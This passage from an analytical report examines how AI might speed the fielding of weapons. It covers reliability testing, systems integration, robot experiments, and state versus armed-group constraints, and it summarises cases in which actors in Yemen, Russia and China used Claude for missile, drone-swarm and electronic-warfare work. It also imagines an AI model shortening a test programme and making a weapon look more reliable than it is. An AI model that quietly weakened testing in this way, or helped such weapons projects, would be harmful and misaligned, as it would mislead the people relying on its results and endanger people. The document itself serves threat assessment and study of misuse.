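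Researchers have already run a similar comparison in the cockpit. FlightGlobal reports that 24 students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 business jet through safety scenarios with and without an AI assistant. The assistant runs on an iPad and searches manuals and checklists when a pilot notices something wrong, according to Stanford (2026), whose researchers developed it. The trial looked at the pilots' workload and decisions, so it doesn't show how fast engineers would repair an aircraft. But researchers could easily adapt its design to a test team by planting the same faults in a harmless product and giving some of the engineers the model.

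### When faster testing is weaker testing

A model asked to shorten a test programme could remove trials that mattered. The weapon might still pass, and the earlier fielding date would look like an improvement. The table gives the chance that weapons of different quality would complete tests of three, eight and 16 shots without a failure.

| True reliability | 3 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
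| 95% | 86% | 66% | 44% |
| 80% | 51% | 17% | 3% |
| 60% | 22% | 2% | Almost none |

Suppose a team halves a 16-shot test by counting eight simulated successes as real ones. If the simulation would have shown success whatever the weapon's faults, eight successful live shots demonstrate only 82% reliability at 80% confidence, while the team reports 90%. A weapon that works 80% of the time would be about six times as likely to pass as in the full live test.

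Test conditions matter as much as the number of trials. A survey drone that succeeds on 95% of flights in calm weather and 60% in rain would have a 44% chance of completing 16 calm flights without a failure, but about a 1% chance if half of them were in rain. A planner who moved all the flights to calm days would avoid weather delays but also hide the drone's poor performance in rain. This could happen unintentionally, because calm days are easier to schedule.

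Programmes already face this choice without AI. DefenseScoop reports that three American hypersonic weapons are at risk of arriving late or reaching users before being fully demonstrated. Schmidt and Guertin add that cutting tests can slow a weapon's adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on equipment whose limits they don't know. An earlier delivery date would then overstate the gain in speed, even if the weapon worked.

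### Holding reliability fixed in a study

A study of test planning should require every team to meet the same reliability standard and compare how long they take. The researchers should set the standard before work begins, including the confidence level, the number of failures allowed and the mix of conditions. *Reliability Demonstration*, a chapter of a British manual on defence equipment, says that producer and consumer must agree their risks when they plan a test, because those risks depend on the number of units and the length of testing.

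Teams can plan their own trials with or without AI, but independent testers should run the final test. The testers should not know which teams had the model, and they should pick units at random from each team's output. A team's clock stops only when its product passes, so time spent on repairs and further attempts counts. A team that has not passed by the end of the study stays in the data as unfinished, because dropping it would make its group look faster.

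Wilson and Farrow's method suits this arrangement because it separates planning a test from judging the result. The producer's beliefs and past data help determine how many units to test. The analysis can then start from a sceptical assumption, such as only a 5% chance that the product beats the target, and the new results have to be strong enough to overcome it. In an uplift study, a team could use the model's predictions to plan its trials, but the predictions would not count as evidence that the product works.

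The final test also has to be large enough to detect a drop in reliability. Researchers need about 200 units from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 90% and 80% reliability at the usual 5% significance level. They need more if units from the same team tend to share faults. That is too many missiles to fire for a study, but researchers could run a test of that size with a proxy system, a harmless product of similar complexity that teams build in place of a weapon, such as a valve that a machine can open and close hundreds of times a day. For products that have to run continuously, they could count failures over a fixed period, as *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) does for self-driving cars.

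If the budget is too small for a test of that size, the study should report the time and the estimated reliability together, with the uncertainty in each. Suppose teams with AI finish 30% sooner, but their products could be anywhere from five points more reliable to 15 points less reliable. The study would then have shown faster testing, but not yet fielding uplift.

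## Measuring help with systems integration

A component can pass all its maker's tests and still fail once engineers connect it to another. Systems integration is the work of preventing and correcting such failures, and it slowed the fielding of the SDB II guided bomb on each new aircraft. A written test cannot easily measure AI's help with integration, because the documents used to write the questions often leave out the most troublesome faults.

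### How working parts fail together

A small survey drone built from bought-in parts could suffer any of these failures.

| Source of failure | The part on its own | The assembled drone |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The camera measures distance correctly, in feet | The flight computer reads the number as metres |
| Timing | The position sensor is accurate | Readings arrive a tenth of a second late, so at 15 metres per second the drone is 1.5 metres from where the computer places it |
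| Power | The flight computer runs for days on a steady supply | The motors draw a surge at take-off, the voltage dips and the computer restarts |
| Heat | The processor stays cool on an open bench | A sealed case traps the heat and the processor slows down |
| Interference | The satellite receiver picks up a clear signal | Electrical noise from the motors drowns the signal |
| Software versions | The camera and computer worked together last month | The camera's maker has since changed the format of its messages |
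| Undocumented behaviour | The height sensor works whenever it has a signal | When it loses the signal it repeats its last reading, which the manual doesn't mention |

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of components. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n components, so 10 components form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have to work out which ones do, and some faults appear only when three components interact. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reports that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Onboard software grew from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35.

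### Fitting weapons to the F-35

Many of the countries that fly the F-35 want it to carry their own weapons. Conlin (2026), who leads the engineering work on partner countries' weapons, says in *F-35 Weapons Integration Analysis and Improvement* that adding a weapon takes more than 90 months on average from the formal requirement. The F-35 programme is fitting 15 new weapons while supporting 14 older ones.

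| Step | What engineers and officials do | Reported time or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Agree the work and its price | 4 to 72 months from the request for proposals to the full award |
| Carrying equipment | Develop launchers, pylons and adapters | Three to seven years for major items |
| Aircraft software | Write the code through which aircraft and weapon exchange data | Two-week tasks within 12-week blocks |
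| Laboratory tests | Run that code in an integration laboratory | 15 to 104 six-hour shifts per weapon |
| Wind tunnel | Study how the weapon separates from the aircraft | 12 months on average, after a wait that can last years |
| Safety flights | Check that the aircraft can carry and release the weapon | 8 to 108 flights for each version of the aircraft |
| Software flights | Check the exchange of data, ending with a live firing | 7 to 80 flights per weapon |
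| Certification | Review the results and approve the weapon | Six months on average |

The steps overlap, so their times don't add up to the total time. For example, officials often let work begin before they have agreed on the full price, so even a 72-month negotiation doesn't delay the work by 72 months.

The test flights explain little of the delay. SPEAR 3, a British missile, needs an estimated 118 flights. At one per working day, those would take less than six months, or about seven months with the usual repeats, but the programme expects the missile seven years late. The weapons compete with each other, and with the rest of the aircraft's upgrades, for one integration laboratory and a small fleet of test aircraft.

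Weapons can also delay one another through the aircraft's software. Each new release carries many changes, so a delay to one holds up the others. Conlin describes one late release that delayed every weapon by years. Standard interfaces were supposed to reduce the integration work, but the aircraft and weapon suppliers interpreted the standard's requirements differently.

Norway's Joint Strike Missile shows that time saved in one stage of integration can be lost before the weapon is fielded. Norway bought test missiles early and used gaps in the flight schedule, so the safety flights finished 18 months ahead of plan, but the missile is still running 38 months late. Only one of the 13 weapons in the original plan met its schedule, a British air-to-air missile that arrived five months early. The British government had paid for early delivery and reused test data from the missile's previous version.

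Conlin thinks any single remedy would save a few months at best. His evidence comes mostly from internal documents, some several years old, and not all of his totals match his tables. For instance, the flights he lists add up to 869, but he gives 2,354 in the text. His figures for individual weapons are therefore more useful than his totals.

### Why integration is hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli argue that this kind of difficulty protects countries that already make advanced weapons. Copying a rival's weapon saves time only if the imitator can acquire the laboratories, factories and skills that the design requires, and if the knowledge of how to make the weapon spreads easily. In their view, both conditions held around 1900, but growing complexity has since undermined them.

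Japan had more trouble matching foreign weapons in the late twentieth century than in the early twentieth. In 1905 its navy mostly used British-built warships, yet by 1913 Japan had built two that were faster and larger than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s, after decades of working with American manufacturers, Japan developed the F-2 fighter from the American F-16, but the F-2 was no better and cost at least twice as much to produce.

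The main reason, Gilli and Gilli argue, is that much of the knowledge is tacit: people learn it through experience and can't fully write it down. A production engineer with 30 years' experience may recognise that one design will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. Stolen drawings leave this knowledge out. Mauro Gilli said in an interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019), that the drawings might also be out of date or omit the integration process. He gave the example of a perfect component that corrodes because of the part next to it.

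Professor Farley's article in The Diplomat, *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), offers other explanations for the gap, noting that export controls and intellectual property law also keep countries such as China from getting the industrial tools they need. It adds that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which states share technology willingly. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, but agrees that advanced technology is hard to copy.

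China's more recent progress also counts against a strong version of the argument. The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026) cites outside estimates that China spends $20 billion to $50 billion a year on military research, compared with about $140 billion in the United States, and reports that China keeps introducing advanced systems. But these systems may not match American ones, and Gilli and Gilli claimed only that catching up would take a long time.

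Their argument has held up less well for cheap drones. In the 2019 interview, Mauro Gilli said that reliable drones were much harder to develop than most people acknowledged, and that the debate on drone warfare had almost faded away. Russia and Ukraine have since used small drones in enormous numbers, and they accept failure rates that no air force would tolerate in a fighter. In their reply to Farley, *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli argue that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. Integration know-how is a much stronger barrier for weapons that can't be allowed to fail than for weapons that users are willing to lose.

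### Which know-how a model could supply

An AI model could most plausibly help with integration knowledge that is written down but that nobody has put together. It could read the aircraft and weapon suppliers' documents, find the sentence in the standard that they interpret differently, and flag it before anyone builds the parts. Undocumented behaviour is harder, because the model can suggest an experiment to expose it, but somebody has to run the experiment on the real part.

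Tacit knowledge may be less secure than Gilli and Gilli thought, because AI models can learn patterns that nobody has written down as rules. But they need examples to learn from, and the records of failed tests and abandoned designs are mostly in the archives of the firms that did the work. A model might therefore help an experienced manufacturer more than a newcomer. It could also help that manufacturer keep its skills, which Andrea Gilli says decay quickly when engineers stop using them. No study has tested either possibility.

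Some obstacles arise because organisations struggle to reach agreements. F-35 engineers estimate that accurate computer models of how weapons separate from the aircraft would cut flight tests by 30%. The models need proprietary data from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, and the programme office is having difficulty agreeing terms for sharing it. A better AI model wouldn't resolve that. Other organisational failures happen because people don't read documents closely. Lockheed Martin once priced 17 work packages, totalling more than 6,800 hours of labour, even though it had signed a plan assigning that work to a US Air Force office. A model with both documents could probably have spotted the overlap in minutes.

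The value of the help also depends on how close an actor is to finishing. In The Washington Post, Gilli and Gilli cited an estimate by engineers on the F-117, an early stealth aircraft, that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the project's cost. They concluded that information on how to produce one material might be the turning point for a country in those final stages. The same information from a model would be almost useless to a country that had barely started.

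### Experiments with real robots

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is one of the few experiments in which people with and without AI had to get unfamiliar hardware working. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Each team had one day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with its own program, and finally without human steering.

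The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six, and neither got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. On the four programming tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team took 361. The biggest gain came in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim, gave up on the easiest method and still had no connection at lunch. The gap would probably have been wider if the organisers had not eventually given them a hint.

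Claude didn't help with everything. Once connected, the team without Claude wrote its control program faster, although the program was harder to use. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects.

With one team on each side, some of the difference may come from the people rather than the AI. The participants also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them more than it would slow people who had never relied on it.

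Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, later gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Over three trials, the model finished the same four tasks in an average of nine minutes and 35 seconds, but it still couldn't fetch the ball. Less than a year earlier, the best Claude model had got stuck on connecting to the robot. The follow-up had no new human teams, so it measures what the model can do rather than uplift. The robot was also a commercial product with plenty of information online, so it was easier to connect to than a part whose maker shares nothing.

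Experienced engineers, by contrast, did worse with AI. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* reports a trial with four people at a company that programs industrial robots, each with at least seven years' experience of the software. They worked on six types of task on two days, eight weeks apart, with limits of 30 to 60 minutes per task. The trial used a crossover design, in which each engineer did half the tasks with an AI agent on the first day and swapped on the second, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without the agent. The engineers finished four of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it.

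Two of the tasks were similar to integration. In one, the engineers had to fit new code into an existing program without breaking it. All four attempts without AI were finished in 18 to 42 minutes, while all three with the agent ran out of time at 60 minutes. In the other, the engineers had to find eight planted errors. On the second day, both engineers without AI fixed all eight, while the engineer with the agent left six unfixed. Engineers with the agent did as well as or better than those without it only on highly repetitive code.

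The trial is weaker evidence about the best current models. The agent ran on an open-weight model because customer data had to stay on the company's own server. It could read the code but not see the simulated robot move. The engineers sent it even trivial changes, and long conversations led it away from solutions that had been nearly right. One engineer missed the second day. The team leader, who judged the quality of the work, knew which solutions had used AI. Nobody ran the solutions on a physical robot.

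Project Fetch gave novices a strong model and unfamiliar equipment, while the engineers had a weaker model and equipment they knew well. The results fit the idea that AI helps people most with what they don't already know, but the difference between the models could explain them equally well. Giving novices and experts the same model and hardware would show which explanation is right.

### Real parts in a simulated world

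A fully simulated test can miss integration faults. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, a model matched the reference software on four of five simulated drone tasks. Errors from the fifth task, mapping the rooms, spread to the other tasks and stopped a real drone from flying between rooms.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing is a compromise between simulation and flight. Engineers connect the real flight computer to a second computer that simulates the rest of the drone, the wind and the ground. The simulator sends the signals that real sensors would send. The flight computer responds with motor commands, and the simulator calculates how the drone would move and sends the next signals. This loop repeats many times a second. Engineers can replace simulated parts with real ones one at a time, so when a fault appears they know which part to suspect first.

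Real components make a better test bed than simulation alone because a simulator contains only the behaviour that its programmers knew about. If a height sensor repeats its last reading after losing the signal but the manual doesn't mention this, a simulated sensor written from the manual won't do it. Real components also have their own delays, software versions and power demands. Faults caused by heat and interference are harder to reproduce, and engineers usually need the real case and motors to find them.

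The bench has advantages over real flight for an uplift study too. A crash destroys no aircraft, and the researchers can give every team the same gust of wind or cut the same signal at the same moment. The main disadvantage is speed, because real components run in real time. A thousand ten-minute flights would occupy one bench for about a week, while a pure simulation might finish them in minutes. A study should therefore count the time teams spend waiting for a bench, just as the F-35's weapons have to wait for its laboratory. It should also end with a few real flights, since a team could tune its software to the simulator's quirks.

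### Three measures of integration help

Researchers can compare the number of faults that engineers find before and after first assembly to see whether AI helps them catch faults while they are still cheap to correct. They should count only confirmed faults, so that false alarms don't improve a model's score. They should report both the number of faults and the proportion found before assembly. A team that finds 12 faults before assembly and four after has the same proportion as one that finds 30 and ten, but its product had 16 known faults rather than 40.

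Some faults will stay hidden. Researchers can plant faults of their own and see how many each team finds, or they can estimate the total by having two groups inspect the same product separately. If one group finds a faults, the other finds b, and c faults are on both lists, the total is roughly

N = a × b / c

If two groups find 20 and 15 faults with ten in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. They have found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain. The estimate is sound only if the groups search independently. If both use the same AI model, they may notice and miss the same things. With 14 faults in common, the estimate would fall to about 21, the number of different faults they would have found, and the product would wrongly appear to have no hidden faults.

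The time to close an interface fault should run from the first symptom until both parts pass a joint test with their final software. Two organisations usually own such a fault, so the record should show, for each day, whether each was working on it or waiting. Repairs also wait for software releases. Suppose releases come every 12 weeks and an AI model cuts diagnosis from ten days to one. About one repair in nine would then make an earlier release and arrive 12 weeks sooner, while the rest would arrive no sooner. The average saving would still be nine days, but a study of five faults would more likely than not find no saving.

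The share of units that work on first integration, without rework, comes closest to what users care about. It is the equivalent of first-pass yield in a factory. Researchers should record the first unit separately from later ones, because a design mistake breaks every unit, while variation between parts breaks only some.

The first unit gives only one yes-or-no result per team, so the measure is expensive. If half the teams without AI succeeded and three-quarters of those with it did, researchers would need about 58 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each team to integrate several small products would give more data for less money. The parts would have to change each time, or later attempts would mostly test what the team remembered.

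## State programmes and armed groups compared

The novices and engineers in the integration trials started with different skills, and AI seemed to change their results by very different amounts. Organisations that build weapons differ far more than the novices and engineers did. A government with missile factories and a group of twenty people in a rented workshop could get the same answer from a model and find it useful in quite different ways.

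Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluators' assumptions about the attacker are routinely implicit, inconsistent or poorly grounded. Zhang proposes describing the actor by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Evaluators would fix this description before testing begins, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial so that they can't change the question to suit the results.

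Zhang wrote the list mainly for developers of open-weight models, with CBRN weapons and cyber attacks in mind. For conventional weapons, it should also have separate entries for materials, factory capacity and the failure rate that an actor will accept. That rate largely determines how much testing a weapon needs.

| Constraint | State programme | Armed group without a state sponsor |
|---|---|---|
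| Expertise | Engineers in most fields, but never enough of them | A few capable people, and whole fields with nobody |
| Materials | Buys openly at home, though sanctions or shortages can block particular parts | Depends on shops, smuggling, theft and captured stock |
| Production | Has factories, which may be full or slow to expand | Has workshops at best, so making hundreds of identical units is hard |
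| Test sites | Has proper ranges, with a queue for them | Has no queue, but a loud or visible test can expose the group |
| Approvals and budgets | Reviews, contracts and annual budgets | One leader can decide in a day, but the money may run out |
| Accepted failure rate | Low for aircraft and missiles, higher for cheap drones in wartime | Often high, because a few successes may be enough |
| Secrecy | Can guard its sites and punish leaks | A supplier, a neighbour or an accident can end the project |

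These are typical cases, and the constraints affect one another. For example, a group with plenty of money can buy more materials, but large orders attract attention.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which ran the simulated drone tests, expects models to give small groups expertise they never had and to give states extra engineering labour. Both fall under expertise in the table, so their value depends on what else an actor lacks.

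### Less bureaucracy, fewer factories

Armed groups may benefit more from AI than states do because they have no requirements committee or annual budget and don't compete with other programmes for a test range. These constraints caused much of the SDB II guided bomb's delay. A group without them would gain proportionally more from faster design, as the invented small project did. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, makes the broader claim that a handful of people can now mount operations that once took "legions of spies, engineers or hackers".

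That is more plausible for spies and hackers, who work mostly with information, than for weapons engineers, who also need materials and production capacity. Armed groups are short of both.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had most of what a small group could want, including money, trained chemists, thousands of followers and rural compounds that the police rarely entered. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and colleagues (2011) interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study of how the cult developed its weapons. Its chemists could make small amounts of sarin in a laboratory in 1993. The cult then built a plant that its leaders expected to produce about 70 tonnes, but after repeated leaks and accidents it made only tens of kilograms, less than a thousandth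 of the planned amount.

Secrecy also slowed the cult. In January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces linked to sarin near one of its compounds, and the cult destroyed its stock and disguised the plant. Two months later, its chemists rushed to make the sarin for the subway attack. The sarin was impure and the method of delivery was crude. The attack killed far fewer people than the cult's leaders had hoped.

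The cult also tried to copy a Soviet assault rifle. Followers brought back a sample and measurements from Russia, so they had a complete design already proven in military service. They planned to make about 1,000 rifles, but by most accounts had finished only one when the police raided the compounds. A perfect rifle design from an AI model would not have helped, because they already had a working one. Help with manufacturing engineering might have been more useful, although nobody can know whether it would have made either project succeed.

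Islamic State, which held large parts of Iraq and Syria from 2014, fielded armed drones quickly. It bought small commercial drones and adapted some to drop grenade-sized munitions. In October 2016 a booby-trapped drone killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and within a few months the group was carrying out dozens of drone attacks a month. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, later recalled about 70 drones in the air within 24 hours during the battle for Mosul.

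Islamic State had to do very little of the work between design and fielding itself. The drones came from the factory with working motors, cameras, radios and autopilots, and the group already had munitions. It also controlled territory where its members could modify and fly the drones without hiding, and it lost only a cheap aircraft when a flight failed. Its main remaining problem was buying enough drones. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Don Rassler, Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, 2018) traces how the group solved this problem by using companies and purchasing agents in several countries.

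Islamic State was also rather bureaucratic. Documents from Mosul included standard forms that drone crews used to record their flights and work through checklists. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones, found in 2016 that the group's workshops made mortar bombs and rockets to common specifications, with regular quality checks. Paperwork like this lets an organisation repeat a process with new people.

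Aum had less red tape than Islamic State and a better rifle design than it could have drawn itself, yet it produced almost nothing. Two groups are too few to settle the matter, and Islamic State was fighting a war while Aum was hiding from the police. But the comparison suggests that freedom from bureaucracy helps mostly when a group can buy the difficult parts ready-made. The group may then lack only software or clever adaptation, and AI models are strong at both. The advantage may not last. Islamic State's drone campaign faded as its enemies brought in jammers and it lost the cities where it had built and flown the drones.

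A model that writes documents well could also help states more than armed groups, since only states have many approvals to write for.

### Six conventional-weapons cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a rare account of real weapons developers using an AI model. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and six of its cases concern conventional weapons. The people involved used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Mythos class.

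| Case | Who was behind it, on the company's assessment | Where Claude helped | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided rocket and two missile programmes | A cell in northern Yemen | Design, integration, finding the cause of a failure | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Drone swarm | Freelancers in Russia | Design, integration, simulated tests | Loaded code onto real circuit boards |
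| Anti-torpedo system | Someone linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | Requirement, design, approval documents, test planning | Drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages |
| Electronic-warfare planning | A Chinese defence researcher | Software design | Built 12 versions of a suite with about 16 modules |
| Procurement | A purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau | Finding suppliers, writing tenders, tracking prices | Ran five lines of work, some of them civilian |
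| Intelligence on directed-energy weapons | A Chinese intelligence writer who led a team of three | Research on foreign weapons and their suppliers | Wrote briefings for senior officials |

According to Anthropic, the people developing weapons software already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. None of the six cases shows a beginner building a weapon from nothing.

### State-backed groups and small contractors

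Anthropic does not name the organisation behind the Yemeni cell, but Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* says the details point to the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement that controls much of northern Yemen and has a large arsenal of missiles and drones. If so, the cell was somewhere between an armed group and a state. A sponsor can send parts and advice, and territory provides space for workshops and test launches, so the cell would be less constrained in several ways than an ordinary armed group. Software could then become the limiting factor.

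The cell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. Its members ran several copies of the model at once, so that one wrote code while another did research and another checked the code. They worked on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and a set of missile variants that included a hypersonic glider. According to Outlook India's *How A Yemen-Based Houthi Weapons Cell Used Claude To Develop Missile Software?*, the cell intended some of the modelling to reduce its reliance on physical tests.

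Within hours of test-firing the guided rocket, the cell's members were asking Claude why the test had apparently failed, whereas more than 15 months passed between two tests of the T-7A trainer's escape system. This contrast is the best evidence in the six cases for the argument about bureaucracy, but the T-7A figure runs from one test to the next, while the Yemeni figure runs only to the start of the diagnosis. A fair comparison would measure the time until a corrected rocket flew, and there is no public evidence that one did. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

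Banning the cell's accounts did not return it to where it had started, because its members had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude. A study that measured only the period of use would miss the uplift that lasts after access ends.

The Russian team was a small contractor. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic assesses that the group had ties to a regional university and a research centre but was not a state entity. The group claimed funding from three Russian state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. One was the Advanced Research Foundation, which The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes as a state defence research body sometimes compared to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

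The freelancers began the operation in mid-May 2026 and wrote software to coordinate a group of attack drones, including a model that could choose targets and order detonation without a human decision. Since the cases end in August, the team reached tests on real circuit boards within three and a half months at most. It is hard to tell how much AI sped this up, because some of the people may have worked on the problem before and nobody recorded how long a similar team took without AI. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* notes that it is unclear whether the team tested the system in the field.

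Contractors like these can decide quickly and may have specialist skills, but they have no army to equip and probably no factory. To field a weapon, they would need a customer to approve it, pay for it, arrange production and train crews, which would bring back the slow parts of a state programme. But a wartime army that buys drones in bulk may accept a working prototype much faster than a peacetime air force would accept a trainer jet.

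### Paperwork, planning software and purchasing

The anti-torpedo case is the clearest example of AI helping with approvals. The user had Claude draft a specification for the system that aims and times an anti-torpedo weapon. Approval by a Chinese manufacturer would have moved the project to technical certification and operational testing. For a separate proposal, the user had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer, then used its criticisms to improve the next draft. The user also had Claude build parts of the software and write a list of tests to validate it.

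Anthropic concludes that this shortened the work on compliance documents and the usual cycle of human review. How much time the whole project saved depends on what happened after the user submitted the documents, which is unknown. Better drafts could bring a decision forward if reviewers were waiting for a good proposal, but if they already had a backlog, a tool that lets everyone write 200 pages with little effort could lengthen it.

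The electronic-warfare suite was software, so its author could get much closer to a finished product without a factory. It mapped an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts, estimated the effect of jamming and ranked the targets. During the project the author changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The author had links to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The software went through twelve versions, which is evidence of a serious effort but not that any military adopted it. A planning tool reaches users only when a military adopts it, gives it accurate data about enemy equipment and trains staff to rely on it.

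The procurement case is the only one of the six in which the model mainly helped an actor obtain goods. The Russian manager looked for sensors, solar-cell wafers and oxygen equipment for aircrew through suppliers in China, and worked on encryption systems and a hospital contract for a National Guard unit. Claude and automated browsing tools gathered prices and links for about 40 items per tender, work that had previously needed a clerk. Anthropic says the actor's briefings described some of the purchases as a way round European trade controls. It could not confirm that every final customer belonged to the government or the defence industry.

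This kind of help could matter a lot to a state under sanctions, whose engineers may be waiting for a sensor that nobody will sell them directly. The relevant measure would be the number of days from request to accepted delivery.

The intelligence case involves work done before design. The user had Claude help study a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon for stopping drones and identify its component suppliers, so that Chinese engineers could copy the weapon, counter it and compare it with their own. In an espionage case, Russian operators used AI throughout their hacking. They stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and worked out its parts list and suppliers. Anthropic attributes this to an actor consistent with a known Russian state-linked group. Such theft can save a state some design work, but Gilli and Gilli's argument about tacit knowledge still applies to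 whatever the state then tries to build.

### Placing the cases on the V and the TRL scale

Anthropic mapped the Yemeni cell's work onto the systems engineering V, from breaking down the requirement to integration and testing. It also used the V for the Russian drone swarm, but set it against Technology Readiness Levels to show how far the work had progressed towards a viable system, and rated the separate systems on that scale. It used the military's targeting cycle for the electronic-warfare suite because the software helps to choose targets.

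The V diagram suits this purpose because, unlike a single score, it shows which kinds of work the model was used for. But it can make a programme look more complete than it is. The Yemeni diagram covers the use of Claude for guidance software, and Anthropic warns that it had limited visibility into the rest of the programme. A team could take its software through every stage on the right arm of the V while the motor or airframe remained unreliable.

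Rating each system in a swarm separately makes sense because one component may run on a circuit board while another exists only as code. By the usual definitions, TRL 4 means that parts work together in a laboratory, and TRL 5 that they work in more realistic simulated conditions. Code on development boards connected to a simulated world is therefore about TRL 4 or 5. The Yemeni rocket flew in a real setting, but the flight failed, so it did not demonstrate the working prototype that TRL 7 requires.

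The six cases include several stages besides design, such as writing requirements, winning approval, buying parts, integration and testing. None includes manufacturing engineering, production in quantity or crew training. The actors may not have got that far, or they may have done that work without a chatbot, or with one and gone undetected. Anthropic says procurement is particularly hard to detect because each request looks mundane. A question about why a factory rejects one part in ten would look even more mundane. Threat reports therefore probably undercount help with the stages that matter most for fielding.

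### What one company can see

Anthropic could observe only what these people did with Claude. The person who wrote the electronic-warfare suite also ran a model on an internal network, and any of the others could have used a competitor's product for part of the work. The company chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so they don't show how common such projects are.

When Anthropic finds a weapons project, it closes the accounts, so the last stage it observes may be the stage at which it intervened. A researcher estimating how long such projects take would have to treat these cases as unfinished, like teams that had not passed a test by the end of a study.

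Elsewhere in its report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. In each of these cases, investigators can observe only what happened with AI. Without Claude, the Yemeni cell might have hired programmers, adapted the free autopilot more slowly or given up on guidance. These possibilities imply very different amounts of uplift.

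AI companies' chat records would be more useful alongside recovered hardware, which governments and United Nations panels have long examined to learn what a group managed to build and use. Chat records show who did the design work and when. If investigators matched a design session to a part from a later weapon, they could date the steps between them, though they would still need to study similar groups without AI to measure how much it helped.

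### States with nuclear infrastructure

For states, the greatest concern about speed may be nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb and technologies that help others detect the attempt. In their formal model, AI improves the weapons technologies along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then quickly, while detection improves in steps as governments invest in it. An index compares the two sides over time. Simulations with different growth rates and levels of investment suggest that a gap could open in which detection alone is not enough.

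The argument applies most strongly to states that already have nuclear infrastructure. Such a state has trained staff, specialised plants and perhaps a legitimate civilian programme, so knowledge could be one of the few things it still lacks. A state without these would still have to acquire them, and large plants are expensive, slow to build and relatively easy to detect through inspections or satellite imagery. An armed group is in a much weaker position than either kind of state.

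Allison and Herzog's results depend on the growth rates they assume, because nobody has measured how much AI speeds up a nuclear programme, and no study could safely measure it directly. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. This uncertainty reflects the limits of Anthropic's tests and does not show that the model would have helped.

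AI could also offset some of the gain by improving detection, since analysts could search satellite images and trade records faster. But for states that already have the infrastructure, the last steps may leave little for outsiders to see. Saving a few months at that stage could matter more than saving years at the start of a programme, because other governments would have less time to respond.

### New actors and earlier weapons

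A state with experienced engineers will probably field its next missile with or without AI, so the harm from AI is that the missile arrives sooner or in greater numbers. Many armed groups may never finish a weapon, so AI could affect whether they field one at all.

An analyst can estimate the harm from speeding up a state's missile programme using the months saved, the production rate and the missile's reliability. Suppose an AI model brings a missile forward by nine months, and the factory makes 100 a month. On any later date before the order is complete, the state will have 900 more missiles than it otherwise would.

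For armed groups, the measure that matters is the chance of finishing. In an invented example, a group has to write working software, obtain materials, build enough units and avoid the police, and the chances of doing each are independent. An AI model raises the chance of getting the software right from 20% to 80%. The chances of obtaining the materials and of avoiding the police are 50% each. The chance of building enough units is 40% for a weapon made mostly from shop-bought parts and 2% for one that needs a factory. Multiplying these chances shows that the model raises the chance of success from 2% to 8% for the first weapon and from 0.1% to 0.4% for the second.

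| Invented weapon | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Expected successes among 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
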